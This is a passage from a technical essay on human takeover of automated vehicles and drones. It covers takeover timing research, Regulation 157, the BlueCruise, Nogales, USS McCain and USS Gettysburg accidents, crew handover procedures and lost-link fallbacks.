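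In two recent experiments, researchers studied what drivers do after their first input. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had 38 drivers take over six times each in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian stepping into the road or a crashed car blocking a lane. Before the request, drivers did nothing, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task. The type of hazard affected how they controlled the car more than the conversation or memory task did. Drivers took longer to get past the pedestrian, and their manoeuvres varied more. Both tasks left the drivers' hands and eyes free, so the results are weak evidence about phone use.

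Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, gave 57 drivers seven seconds to avoid a collision ahead at 100 km/h. All avoided it, but they generally wanted more time, especially in dense traffic. Drivers performed best when they had five to six seconds left after regaining control. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer of 5.3 or 6.35 seconds.

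That result doesn't establish that extra time helps, because every driver had the same seven seconds. Those with five or six seconds left were the ones who had responded within two, and they may have done well because they were quick or alert, or because the situation was easy. To test the effect of extra time, an experimenter would have to vary the time budget independently of the driver's response. The proposal also depends on the car detecting a problem early enough to give the driver eight or nine seconds.

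### Asking the driver to take over

Some cars issue takeover requests far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests with real vehicles in which one car issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Both figures are shorter than the fastest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, so a driver who relied on the request would have left the lane before responding.

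A request can also come too early. Liang and colleagues' review found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, but drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Most importantly, the signal should use sound or vibration, since a driver who is reading may not see a light. Beyond that, Zhang and colleagues doubt that new kinds of signal will save much time, and would focus on preparing and training drivers instead.

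UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, goes further than specifying a good signal. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what the car must do if nobody answers:

- The car gives a visual signal together with sound or vibration, and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds. It keeps driving in the meantime.
- If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the start of the request before it begins this manoeuvre, but may begin at once if it has a severe fault.
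- If the car can foresee its limit, such as the end of the motorway, it has to ask early enough to stop before reaching it.
- If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves by itself.

The car must also keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as open eyes, head movements or use of the controls. If it cannot confirm this, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

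The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed more than ten seconds to take back control. Under the regulation, that driver's car would have begun to stop, which is inconvenient and perhaps dangerous, but much better than carrying on with nobody in control. The ten seconds is the minimum wait before an automatic stop, not evidence that drivers can be ready in that time.

The UN forum that wrote this regulation has since been drafting a global regulation for automated driving systems in general, with adoption planned for June 2026. The drafts rely less on fixed figures such as the ten seconds. They would require manufacturers to present a documented argument that the system is safe, let authorities audit their safety management, and report how the vehicles perform in use.

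### Monitoring the driver: the BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. They must keep watching the road, because the car may not detect a hazard and then cannot prompt them to take over. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and head position. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which this monitoring failed to bring drivers' attention back to the road.

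On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise at night in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. A car ahead had just swerved around the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. In the last five seconds, the driver looked back and forth between the central screen, which was probably showing navigation directions, and the road:

| Looking at | Duration |
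|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The monitoring system rated this driver as attentive. It issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that the driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

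The driver probably also didn't fully understand what the car could do. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, because Ford feared that false detections would cause sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of those two cars died. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, but the driver-monitoring camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. An image showed a rectangular object, likely a phone, held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone look at a phone in that position, the system recorded the person as looking through the windscreen.

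The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. It recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period and detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it. Ford replied in a statement to CNN, carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB and Ford can both be right, since the timer worked as specified. Two crashes cannot show how often such monitoring fails, but they show that a system can measure gaze accurately and still miss inattention.

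### A time budget for taking over

The steps of a takeover can be turned into a check that designers can apply to any vehicle:

**detection + orientation + decision + action + link delay < time to the event**

Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and orientation is rebuilding situation awareness. Action runs from the first input until the vehicle is out of danger. Link delay is zero for a driver in the car. For a remote crew, it is the time the picture takes to reach them plus the time their command takes to reach the aircraft.

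A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 35,800 km above the equator. A signal travels at least 71,600 km up to it and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The picture and the command each make this trip, so distance alone causes a delay of about 0.5 seconds. Video compression, encryption and ground relays add more.

In the table, the driver is approaching a stationary car at 100 km/h. The crew's drone is 300 metres above the ground and has begun to descend at 10 metres per second without a command. Values with an asterisk are assumed for the example.

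| | Driver | Remote aircraft crew |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s* | 5 s* |
| Orientation | 1.2 s* | 10 s* |
| Decision, including reaching for the controls | 1.0 s* | 4 s* |
| Action | 3.0 s* | 6 s* |
| Link delay | 0 s | 1.5 s (0.5 s from physics, 1 s*) |
| **Total** | **5.7 s** | **26.5 s** |
| **Time to the event** | **7 s*** | **30 s*** |
| **Margin** | **1.3 s** | **3.5 s** |

The driver's first three steps add up to 2.7 seconds, in line with the average that Zhang and colleagues found. If the driver is holding a phone, the extra 1.33 seconds they estimate would use up the entire margin. A real driver might hurry and still get round the obstacle, as all of Liang and colleagues' drivers did. But a margin is too small if it depends on every driver hurrying successfully.

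The crew has over four times as long but spends most of it working out what is happening. Halving the link delay would save less than a second, while a display that immediately showed the aircraft's mode and why it was descending might save five. If the same descent began at 200 metres, the crew would have 20 seconds and would be 6.5 seconds too late.

Link delay matters much more if the pilot flies by hand. With a 1.5-second delay, the pilot may make a second correction before seeing the effect of the first, which can make the aircraft swing further each time. It is usually better to send a single command, such as "climb to 500 metres", and let the autopilot carry it out. This works only if the autopilot is not causing the problem.

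Designers should fill in the table with times for a slow crew on a bad day. Liang and colleagues stress in their review that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget that only allows for the average leaves many people without enough time.

### From drivers to military crews

Military crews have some advantages over the drivers in these experiments. They train for emergencies, and Zhang and colleagues found that even one earlier takeover in the same experiment made drivers a second faster. Commanders can also ban phones, limit the length of a watch and put a second person in the room. A car maker can do none of this and has to design for whoever buys the car.

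Driving experiments probably underestimate how long a drone crew would take to respond at the end of a long watch, even if the crew is better trained than the drivers were. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received each takeover request after 30 to 45 seconds of normal driving, and Liang and colleagues' drivers after 30 to 60 seconds. They knew that a request would come soon. A drone crew may watch an uneventful flight for hours, long enough for the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured.

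Remote operators also lack physical cues. According to *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to uncrewed ships, this makes faults harder for remote pilots to diagnose. Ship operators ashore are likely to have the same difficulty and to need time to get back into the loop. They tend to have more time than remote pilots, because ships move much more slowly than aircraft. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, adds that without these cues, operators depend more heavily on information from the system. This is a problem in a takeover, because the system itself may be faulty.

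Competing tasks are probably the largest problem for the newest military roles. A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft is already using both hands and both eyes to fly. The nearest equivalent in the driving research is using a handheld phone, although the pilot, unlike the driver, cannot drop the other task. We therefore cannot assume that such a pilot could take over an uncrewed aircraft as quickly as an operator with no other task.

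Operator monitoring would also need some adapting for a control station. Operators work on screens, so a camera would have to determine whether they are looking at the right window and, ideally, whether they have understood it. Confirming that they are looking at a screen proves little. Asking them to acknowledge important changes gives better evidence, at least until they start pressing the button out of habit. A useful monitor would track lapses over several minutes and alert a supervisor or a second operator who could take over, because another alert may not help an operator who has already ignored two.

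### Keeping the skill to take over

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to examine Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

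The study tested only sixteen pilots, and all of them, unlike some future supervisors, had learned to fly by hand. Still, its finding suggests that pilots should practise navigating without the computer as well as steering by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on suitable routine flights. This maintains handling skills, but a pilot who steers by hand while the computer navigates is practising the skill that fades least.

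Many drone crews, including Watchkeeper's, have no conventional manual flying to practise. They need to rehearse recognising a wrong mode, interpreting an unfamiliar caution and choosing a command that will work in the aircraft's current state. Simulators suit this training because instructors can inject faults that would be too dangerous on a real flight. Instructors should vary the faults and their timing, and sometimes run a session without any, because a crew that knows a failure is due in the next ten minutes doesn't practise the harder task of noticing one it didn't expect.

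### Better takeovers, or no hurried ones

Some specialists would focus on improving takeovers through training, clearer requests, closer monitoring and time budgets that adapt to the person. The opposing view is that a safe system should never depend on a hurried takeover. It would either request help well in advance or handle the emergency itself, so a person would take control only when there was time to do it properly. Zhang and colleagues' recommendations support both views, since they include training drivers and using sensors that detect further ahead, so that drivers have enough time.

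For short emergencies, the second view is clearly right. No amount of training will let a distracted driver respond to a request that comes half a second before the car leaves its lane. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to avoid an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. Some fighters have a similar system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

But this approach needs a safe fallback, and stopping is not always safe, even on a civilian motorway, because other vehicles may hit the stopped one. Both BlueCruise cars crashed into stationary vehicles in a traffic lane. A safe fallback is even harder to find under fire or jamming. The approach also depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong. Watchkeeper WK006 could not have alerted its operators to its false touchdown, because it had not detected the error. In such cases, the only remaining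 protection is a person who notices the problem, however little time they have.

Designers can use the time budget to decide which approach fits which emergency. If a slow crew could finish in time, training and better displays are worth the money. If not, the machine needs an automatic response, and nobody should list the crew as a safeguard in the safety case. When the machine cannot detect an error and the crew has no time to correct it, the best remedy is often to make more time by flying higher or driving more slowly. The drone crew in the example would have had a full minute if the descent had begun at 600 metres. In war, however, an aircraft that flies higher is usually easier for enemy radar to find.

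## Passing control between crews and control stations

Someone who takes over from a machine often has to work out the situation alone. Handovers between people ought to be easier because the person taking over can ask questions, but drone crews have to do a great many of them.

A Reaper typically takes off under a crew near the runway, who fly it by direct radio and then pass it to a second crew connected by satellite. The runway crew takes it back for landing. On long flights, pilots also relieve each other at the same console. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes US border patrols with the Predator B, the manufacturer's name for the Reaper. A typical flight lasted 14 hours, and the pilots changed every couple of hours, or about six times per flight.

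### What has to pass

The incoming operator needs five things:

- Authority: which person and which station now control the vehicle, and whether that includes the camera or weapons.
- Control settings: the positions of levers and switches, and stored values such as the commanded altitude.
- Current mode: which one is active, and whether anything is about to change it.
- Known faults: what has broken, what fails now and then, and which warnings the last crew had learned to ignore.
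- Intentions: what the outgoing operator was about to do, and what they had promised to other people, such as air traffic control.

Software can transfer authority instantly. The other four transfer only if designers have arranged for it or someone passes them on. Settings are hard to transfer because a physical lever at the new station stays where its last user left it, whatever the vehicle is doing. Intentions may be known only to the outgoing operator.

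### A handover step by step

Suppose that a crew called North is handing a reconnaissance drone to a crew called South, at another station.

1. Brief: North explains where the aircraft is, which mode it is in, what it will do next, what is broken and what the plan is. South repeats back anything that could cause a crash.
2. Match settings: South moves every lever and switch to agree with North's, and the crews read the positions out to each other.
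3. Transfer: North releases control and South takes it, while the aircraft is flying steadily, well above the ground and away from other traffic.
4. Acknowledge: South states that it has control, and North confirms that it has given it up.
5. Check the response: South commands a small, harmless change, such as a five-degree turn, and watches the aircraft carry it out. South also checks height, speed and engine.
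6. Keep a way back: North stays at its console, with its settings unchanged, until South is satisfied.

The acknowledgement only establishes that the two crews agree about who has control. Both could be wrong, so South needs the test command.

The full handover might take several minutes, which is too long if a console has frozen or the station is under attack, so crews also need to practise a short version. This could reasonably keep the matching of settings and cut most of the briefing, because South can ask about the plan afterwards, but a lever in the wrong position may bring the aircraft down before then.

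### Civil practice and the NATO standard

For two pilots in one cockpit, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a three-part exchange. The pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "You have the flight controls". The exchange can be this short because both pilots usually share one set of throttles and see the same instruments, so they have hardly any settings or readings to match.

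Air traffic controllers face a problem similar to that of a drone crew at the end of a watch, because much of what the next controller needs to know is in the last one's head. The FAA's handbook for controllers therefore has the incoming controller watch the position first, take a spoken briefing from a checklist that includes equipment status, and then state that they have assumed responsibility. Before leaving, the outgoing controller reviews the position for anything the briefing left out.

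The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, uses "handover" more narrowly, for passing piloting control from one remote pilot station to another. Under its manual on remotely piloted aircraft, only one station should control the aircraft at a time. Alan Hobbs and Beth Lyall, who wrote human-factors guidelines for remote pilot stations for NASA, say a station should be designed to help the two pilots talk to each other and compare settings before control moves. Pilots sharing a cockpit can do both with little effort.

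NATO's STANAG 4586 is designed to let one country's control station work with another country's drone. It defines five levels of control. At level 1, a station only receives the drone's data second-hand. Level 3 adds control of the camera or other payload, level 4 adds control of the flight except for launch and recovery, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. A station sends a digital request for a level, and software specific to that drone returns the level granted. Stations can also give up control or request to override another station.

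| Practice | Authority | Settings and mode | Faults and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit exchange | Three spoken phrases | Mostly shared by both pilots | Separate briefing |
| Air traffic control relief | Spoken statement | Newcomer watches the display first | Checklist briefing, then a review |
| STANAG 4586 | Digital request and grant | Standard status messages | Left to the crews |

The NATO standard is the most exact of the three about authority, which is necessary because one station may control the camera while another flies the aircraft. But a granted request confirms only that the software has changed who is in control. Two allied crews could complete the exchange perfectly without the receiving crew learning that an engine sensor is unreliable. Armed forces that adopt the standard therefore still need something like the air traffic controllers' checklist.

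### Nogales: the lever that stopped the engine

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a control station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent controlled the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console instead, and one of its levers then did a different job:

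| Lever position | When flying the aircraft | When controlling the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which was also the position that would shut down the engine.

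The consoles had frozen twice before take-off that evening, and a log listed 16 such lockups since December. A technician had swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, which seemed to fix the problem. The NTSB pointed out that a swap like this may just move the fault to the backup. The pilot flying at the time of the crash took over at 3 a.m. and remembered the handover briefing as normal, with nothing changed. A useful briefing would have included the lockups and the swapped cards.

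About half an hour later, the pilot's console froze. The checklist for switching consoles required a pilot in each seat, matching levers and readiness to switch back. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use it. The Border Patrol agent got up and left the station, and nobody sat down in the second seat. The recordings show what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control moves to the camera console |
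| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft begins a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all telemetry and video |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not realize why. The pilot had two minutes to move one lever, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot who diagnosed the failure quickly should have been able to restart the engine. The equipment made the failure hard to diagnose. The main screen at the camera console did not show engine data, because camera operators have no use for it. The warning appeared on another screen, among several others in no order of urgency. Every fault set off the same tone, and the technician who heard it thought the satellite link had been lost.

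The pilot thought the second console had frozen too. The pilot and the technician decided to cut the radio link so that the aircraft would climb and fly a stored route by itself, but without engine power it could only glide. An instructor then arrived from a building across the ramp, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions.

The crew also had no good fallback. Returning to the original console would not have helped because it was frozen. A mobile control station had been running nearby for the whole flight, but by the time the crew tried to use it, the aircraft had dropped too low for the station's radio to reach.

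The NTSB attributed the crash to the pilot's failure to use the checklist and to the absence of the instructor, who had to be present for the pilot to be allowed to fly. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B. The pilot's training record was missing five events, including both handover modules, one on the ground and one in the air.

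Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, put more weight on the design. They classify the error as mode confusion and argue that the system should have warned the pilot and refused the transfer while the levers did not match. Their case is strong because another crew had already run into the same problem. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft stopped after its crew switched positions, but they restarted it. A lockout of this kind was proposed after the Nogales crash, but in October 2007 the NTSB was still waiting for the details it needed to judge the change.

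In this kind of emergency, a strict lockout could trap control at the old console, because the computer may not be able to read the levers of a console that has frozen. One solution is to let the pilot override the lockout with a separate, deliberate action. Another is "bumpless" transfer, which comes from industrial process control. The machine keeps its last setting when control moves, and the new lever has no effect until the operator moves it to the matching position. With that design, the Predator's engine would have kept running even though the pilot had forgotten the lever.

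### USS John S. McCain: steering that nobody knew they had

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, near the Singapore Strait, the helmsman of the destroyer USS John S. McCain reported a loss of steering, although the steering was working throughout. About three minutes later, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

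The commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered the crew to split the job. The helmsman would keep steering while a sailor at the next console, the lee helm, controlled the engines. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concludes that someone unintentionally moved steering to the lee helm while moving thrust there. The helmsman's controls then had no effect, and nobody knew that the ship could be steered from the lee helm.

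The crew's attempts to recover made matters worse. The ship has separate throttles for its port and starboard propellers, which operators can link so that one movement sets both. The throttles ended up mismatched, and the uneven thrust pushed the ship off course. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern also briefly turned the rudder to port. These inputs, combined with the lack of steering, took the destroyer into the tanker's path.

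The McCain's steering system was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfer. The NTSB found that a transfer in this mode could be "unintentional" and "unilateral", so one station could take the steering without the other agreeing to release it. A warship has good reason to allow this, because if a missile wrecks one station, nobody there can release the steering. The Predator's lockout involved the same conflict between preventing accidental transfers and allowing emergency ones. The problem on the McCain was that the crew were using the emergency arrangement for an ordinary change of duties in heavy traffic.

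Changing critical controls so close to other vessels was a mistake. The NTSB said it increased the risk, and the crew could easily have made the change an hour earlier in open water. According to the findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the design of the touch screens made errors more likely. The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's weak oversight of the ship, which had led to poor training and procedures.

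According to the maritime news site gCaptain, the board's recommendations included written procedures for transferring control of steering and thrust between all stations, a requirement that helmsmen show they can make these transfers, and the same rest periods for crews that civilian seafarers get. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls starting in the summer of 2020, Professional Mariner reported.

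Mechanical throttles should help with the mismatch, since a sailor can see or feel that two levers are not level. They would help less with steering, because an operator cannot tell from a lever's position which station is in command. At Nogales the lever was mechanical and in plain view, but its position was meaningless to someone who did not know what it now controlled. Each station needs a clear indication of which station controls steering and which controls thrust, and ideally a sound at both stations when control of either is transferred.

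Hardware is only part of the problem. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman hit a merchant ship near Egypt. Investigators compared the accident directly with the Navy's two fatal collisions of 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They blamed poor teamwork on the bridge. A senior Navy official said the service had learned from 2017 but had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea.

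### USS Gettysburg: a fault the watch did not know about

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, two months before that collision, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 fighters from the Truman, the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the returning jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The first jet's two aviators ejected just before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

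Warships recognise their own aircraft partly through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which the ship sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. They also share positions over a data link called Link 16. Both had been unreliable on the Gettysburg for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation quotes several watchstanders (sailors who staff the consoles) on the ship's frequent IFF problems. Yet those on duty during the shootdown did not know that IFF was not working.

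A fault like this makes a missing IFF reply much weaker evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working IFF system gets no reply from one friendly aircraft in 50, and a faulty one gets no reply from one in two. An enemy missile never replies. If the system works, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If it is faulty, silence is only twice as likely from a missile, which is very weak evidence for shooting. The screen looked the same to the watch in either case, and only somebody who knew about the fault could have told them how little the silence meant.

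A change of watch would explain why the operators did not know about the malfunction. The Washington Times (2025) reports that one took place in the ship's combat information center while the jets were returning, and that the new operators were unaware of the malfunction. No other detailed account supports this. Air Force Times, TWZ and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* all describe the investigation at length without mentioning a shift change, and the Navy redacted much of the 152-page public version. The shift change is plausible but unconfirmed. There is better evidence that the operators did not know about the malfunction, and the obvious remedy, whenever they came on duty, is a briefing from a checklist with a line for broken equipment.

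Information also failed to pass between ships. The Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier three days earlier, after operating with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to TWZ, it took no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but Air Force Times reports that it did not reach every unit involved. Later that night, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared in the system as "unknown". Responsibility for the jets was passing between people with different information about which aircraft were airborne, even though no one was handing over direct control of them.

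The investigation blamed the Gettysburg's commanding officer most heavily and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The captain had low situational awareness, and the team in the combat information center could not help restore it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training with the rest of the strike group, a lack of cohesion across it, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. One official in the strike group told investigators that they would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days. In the exercise they had, they worked through a list with no time to try again when something failed.

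According to Task & Purpose, the investigators also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. There was little time to do so, since both launches occurred between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Universal Time. The officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, even though somebody had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

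Other factors besides the failed handover contributed to the shootdown. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the Houthis had responded to the strike sooner than the crew expected. A perfectly briefed watch might still have made the mistake, but it would have had a reason to doubt its screens. The watch on duty wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

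The Navy has since found the IFF software problem on other ships. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, these warships' combat system, and had begun 15 training initiatives. Individual penalties remain secret, though a senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said they could include making people requalify to stand watch.

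### What the mishap statistics leave out

Three accidents are too few to show how common such failures are. The best-known count for military drones comes from a 2006 study by Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable, which found causal human factors in 133 (60%) of 221 mishaps in the US armed forces from fiscal years 1994 to 2003. Skill-based errors, such as slips and lapses of attention, were more common in the Air Force, and violations of rules were more common in the Army.

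Tvaryanas and colleagues used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made those acts likely, supervision, and the organisation. Carrigan and colleagues applied the same system to the Nogales mishap. At the first level they listed the skipped checklist, the empty second seat and the technician who did not help. At the higher levels they listed the design of the lever, the lack of a simulator, the unclear process for approving pilots and complacency about maintenance. A count like that of Tvaryanas and colleagues would record all of these as one mishap involving human factors. A reader who saw only the total might call for more careful pilots and overlook the lever, even though changing it would have protected careless pilots too.

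The 60% is also a share of mishaps, not a rate, so it can rise even when crews perform no worse. Suppose a fleet has 100 mishaps, 60 involving human factors and 40 purely mechanical. If better engines halve the mechanical ones, the human share rises to 75%. This is a concern because, as Carrigan and colleagues note, accidents from mechanical failures in aviation generally have fallen much faster than those from human error.

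The figure is even less useful for judging how dangerous handovers are. An analyst would need to know how many took place, and mishap files contain only the flights that went wrong. Ten crashes in a thousand handovers would be unacceptable, but ten in a million might make handovers safer than the rest of the flight. The count can also omit near misses. The Coast Guard crew of 2004 made the same kind of error as the pilot at Nogales and recovered, but what they learned about the lever did not prevent the second shutdown.

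Armed forces could collect the missing figures fairly easily. The station at Nogales recorded the moment of transfer and the position of the lever one second later. If they logged the same data for every handover, they could count how often settings differed at transfer, including the cases where someone noticed and corrected the lever.

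## Losing the link and facing an opponent who interferes

Crews can pass a drone between control stations only while at least one station can still reach it. A *lost link* is the loss of communication between an uncrewed system and its operator. The system's *fallback state* is what it then does by itself, such as stopping, loitering or returning. Someone has to choose that state before the link fails, without knowing where the vehicle will be or who may be firing at it.

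### What a safe fallback assumes

Designers of civilian systems assume that a fallback state exists and is safer than carrying on. For a car, the fallback is usually to stop, as under Regulation 157.

Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, want lost-link procedures for large civil cargo drones to be predictable, work in many situations and end in a safe landing. Under 2023 guidance from RTCA, an American aviation standards body, a drone that loses its link near its destination flies to the last point it is cleared to, joins the published approach in its flight plan and lands. Controllers keep other aircraft out of its way.

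An armed aircraft over hostile ground gets no such help. Its airfield may be hours away, and the route back may cross air defences that were not there at take-off. Friendly crews may not recognise it, just as the Gettysburg's crew did not recognise two crewed jets. A munition in flight has even fewer options, because it usually cannot land or return to base. It can continue, steer for empty ground or destroy itself, and it may have only seconds left.

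| Fallback | What it needs | What it can cost in war |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or land | Safe ground | The enemy captures or destroys the vehicle |
| Return | Fuel, working navigation and a safe route | The mission ends, and the route may lead the enemy to the launch site |
| Loiter | Fuel and uncontested airspace | The aircraft is an easy target, and crashes if the link never returns |
| Continue | A target and surroundings that have not changed | Nobody can call off the attack |

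The least bad response to a lost link changes during a flight, so a drone may need several fallbacks, and its crew have to know which one is loaded.

### From timeout to reconnection

Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, and Sakakeeny and colleagues describe much the same sequence:

1. Interruption: the signal drops and a timer starts. The aircraft keeps following its last command, because it would get little done if it turned for home at every brief dropout.
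2. Timeout: the timer runs out and the aircraft treats the link as lost. A 2020 working paper for ICAO set this at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and at four minutes elsewhere.
3. Preset behaviour: the aircraft may stay on its route a little longer so that controllers can react. It then diverts, holds or returns.
4. Reconnection: the signal comes back, and control passes from the machine to the operator.
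5. Recovery: the operator works out where the aircraft is, what it has done in the meantime and whether the old plan still makes sense.

At 200 knots, an aircraft covers about 25 km in four minutes while following a command that may no longer suit the situation. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) therefore warn pilots to treat each command as possibly the last. Turning towards rising ground may be unsafe if the aircraft needs a second command to turn away.

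The FAA's *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016) counts a failure in either direction as a lost link, but what the operator can see and do depends on which direction fails. If only the uplink fails, the operator can still watch the aircraft but cannot intervene. If only the downlink fails, commands may get through, but the operator cannot see their effect. If both fail, the operator has only the preset plan to go by. Radio calls to air traffic control are often relayed through the aircraft, so they can be lost too. One pilot told Hobbs and colleagues that after losing the link, the crew realised they did not have the controllers' phone number and took a few minutes to find it.

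The preset plan also goes out of date. According to research that Hobbs cites, pilots may need to update it as often as every ten minutes. One crew had not updated it, and the stored route would have taken the aircraft through terrain. The link held, and the next crew found the mistake at the handover. Another pilot's aircraft kept losing the link and turning for home, which wasted fuel. The pilot set the timer to almost the length of the mission, which solved the fuel problem but largely removed the fallback.

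### A link that came back at the wrong moment

Reconnection sounds like the end of the emergency, but for a Reaper landing at Kanoya, Japan, on 22 August 2023 it was the start. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the times:

| Time | Aircraft | Pilot's throttle lever |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | Touches down | Pulled back to idle |
| 02:02:14 | Loses the uplink and applies full power to take off again | Idle |
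| 02:02:23 | Lifts off | Idle |
| 02:02:29 | Regains the uplink and follows the lever | Idle |
| 02:02:33 | Reaches its highest point and stalls | Idle |
| 02:02:40 | Descending | Full forward, with the nose commanded too high |
| 02:02:44 | Hits the runway | |

The crew saw that the aircraft was going around but didn't realize that its lost-link program was flying it. They missed a loud beep, a red warning and a change in the camera picture. They had dealt with link trouble every day of their deployment, which may have made the warning seem routine. The standard response was to push the throttle to full or switch off the ground antenna unit. This would have left the autopilot flying, so a crew that had lost the link could protect the aircraft by keeping the link down.

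The board blamed the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to follow the go-around procedure, but the design arguably contributed too. Seventeen years after Nogales, an aircraft again responded to a lever that its pilot had left in the wrong position. The Reaper's software cancels all lost-link behaviour as soon as the uplink returns, which is reasonable in cruising flight but dangerous six seconds after lift-off. A "bumpless" transfer would have kept the aircraft climbing.

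### Showing how old the data are

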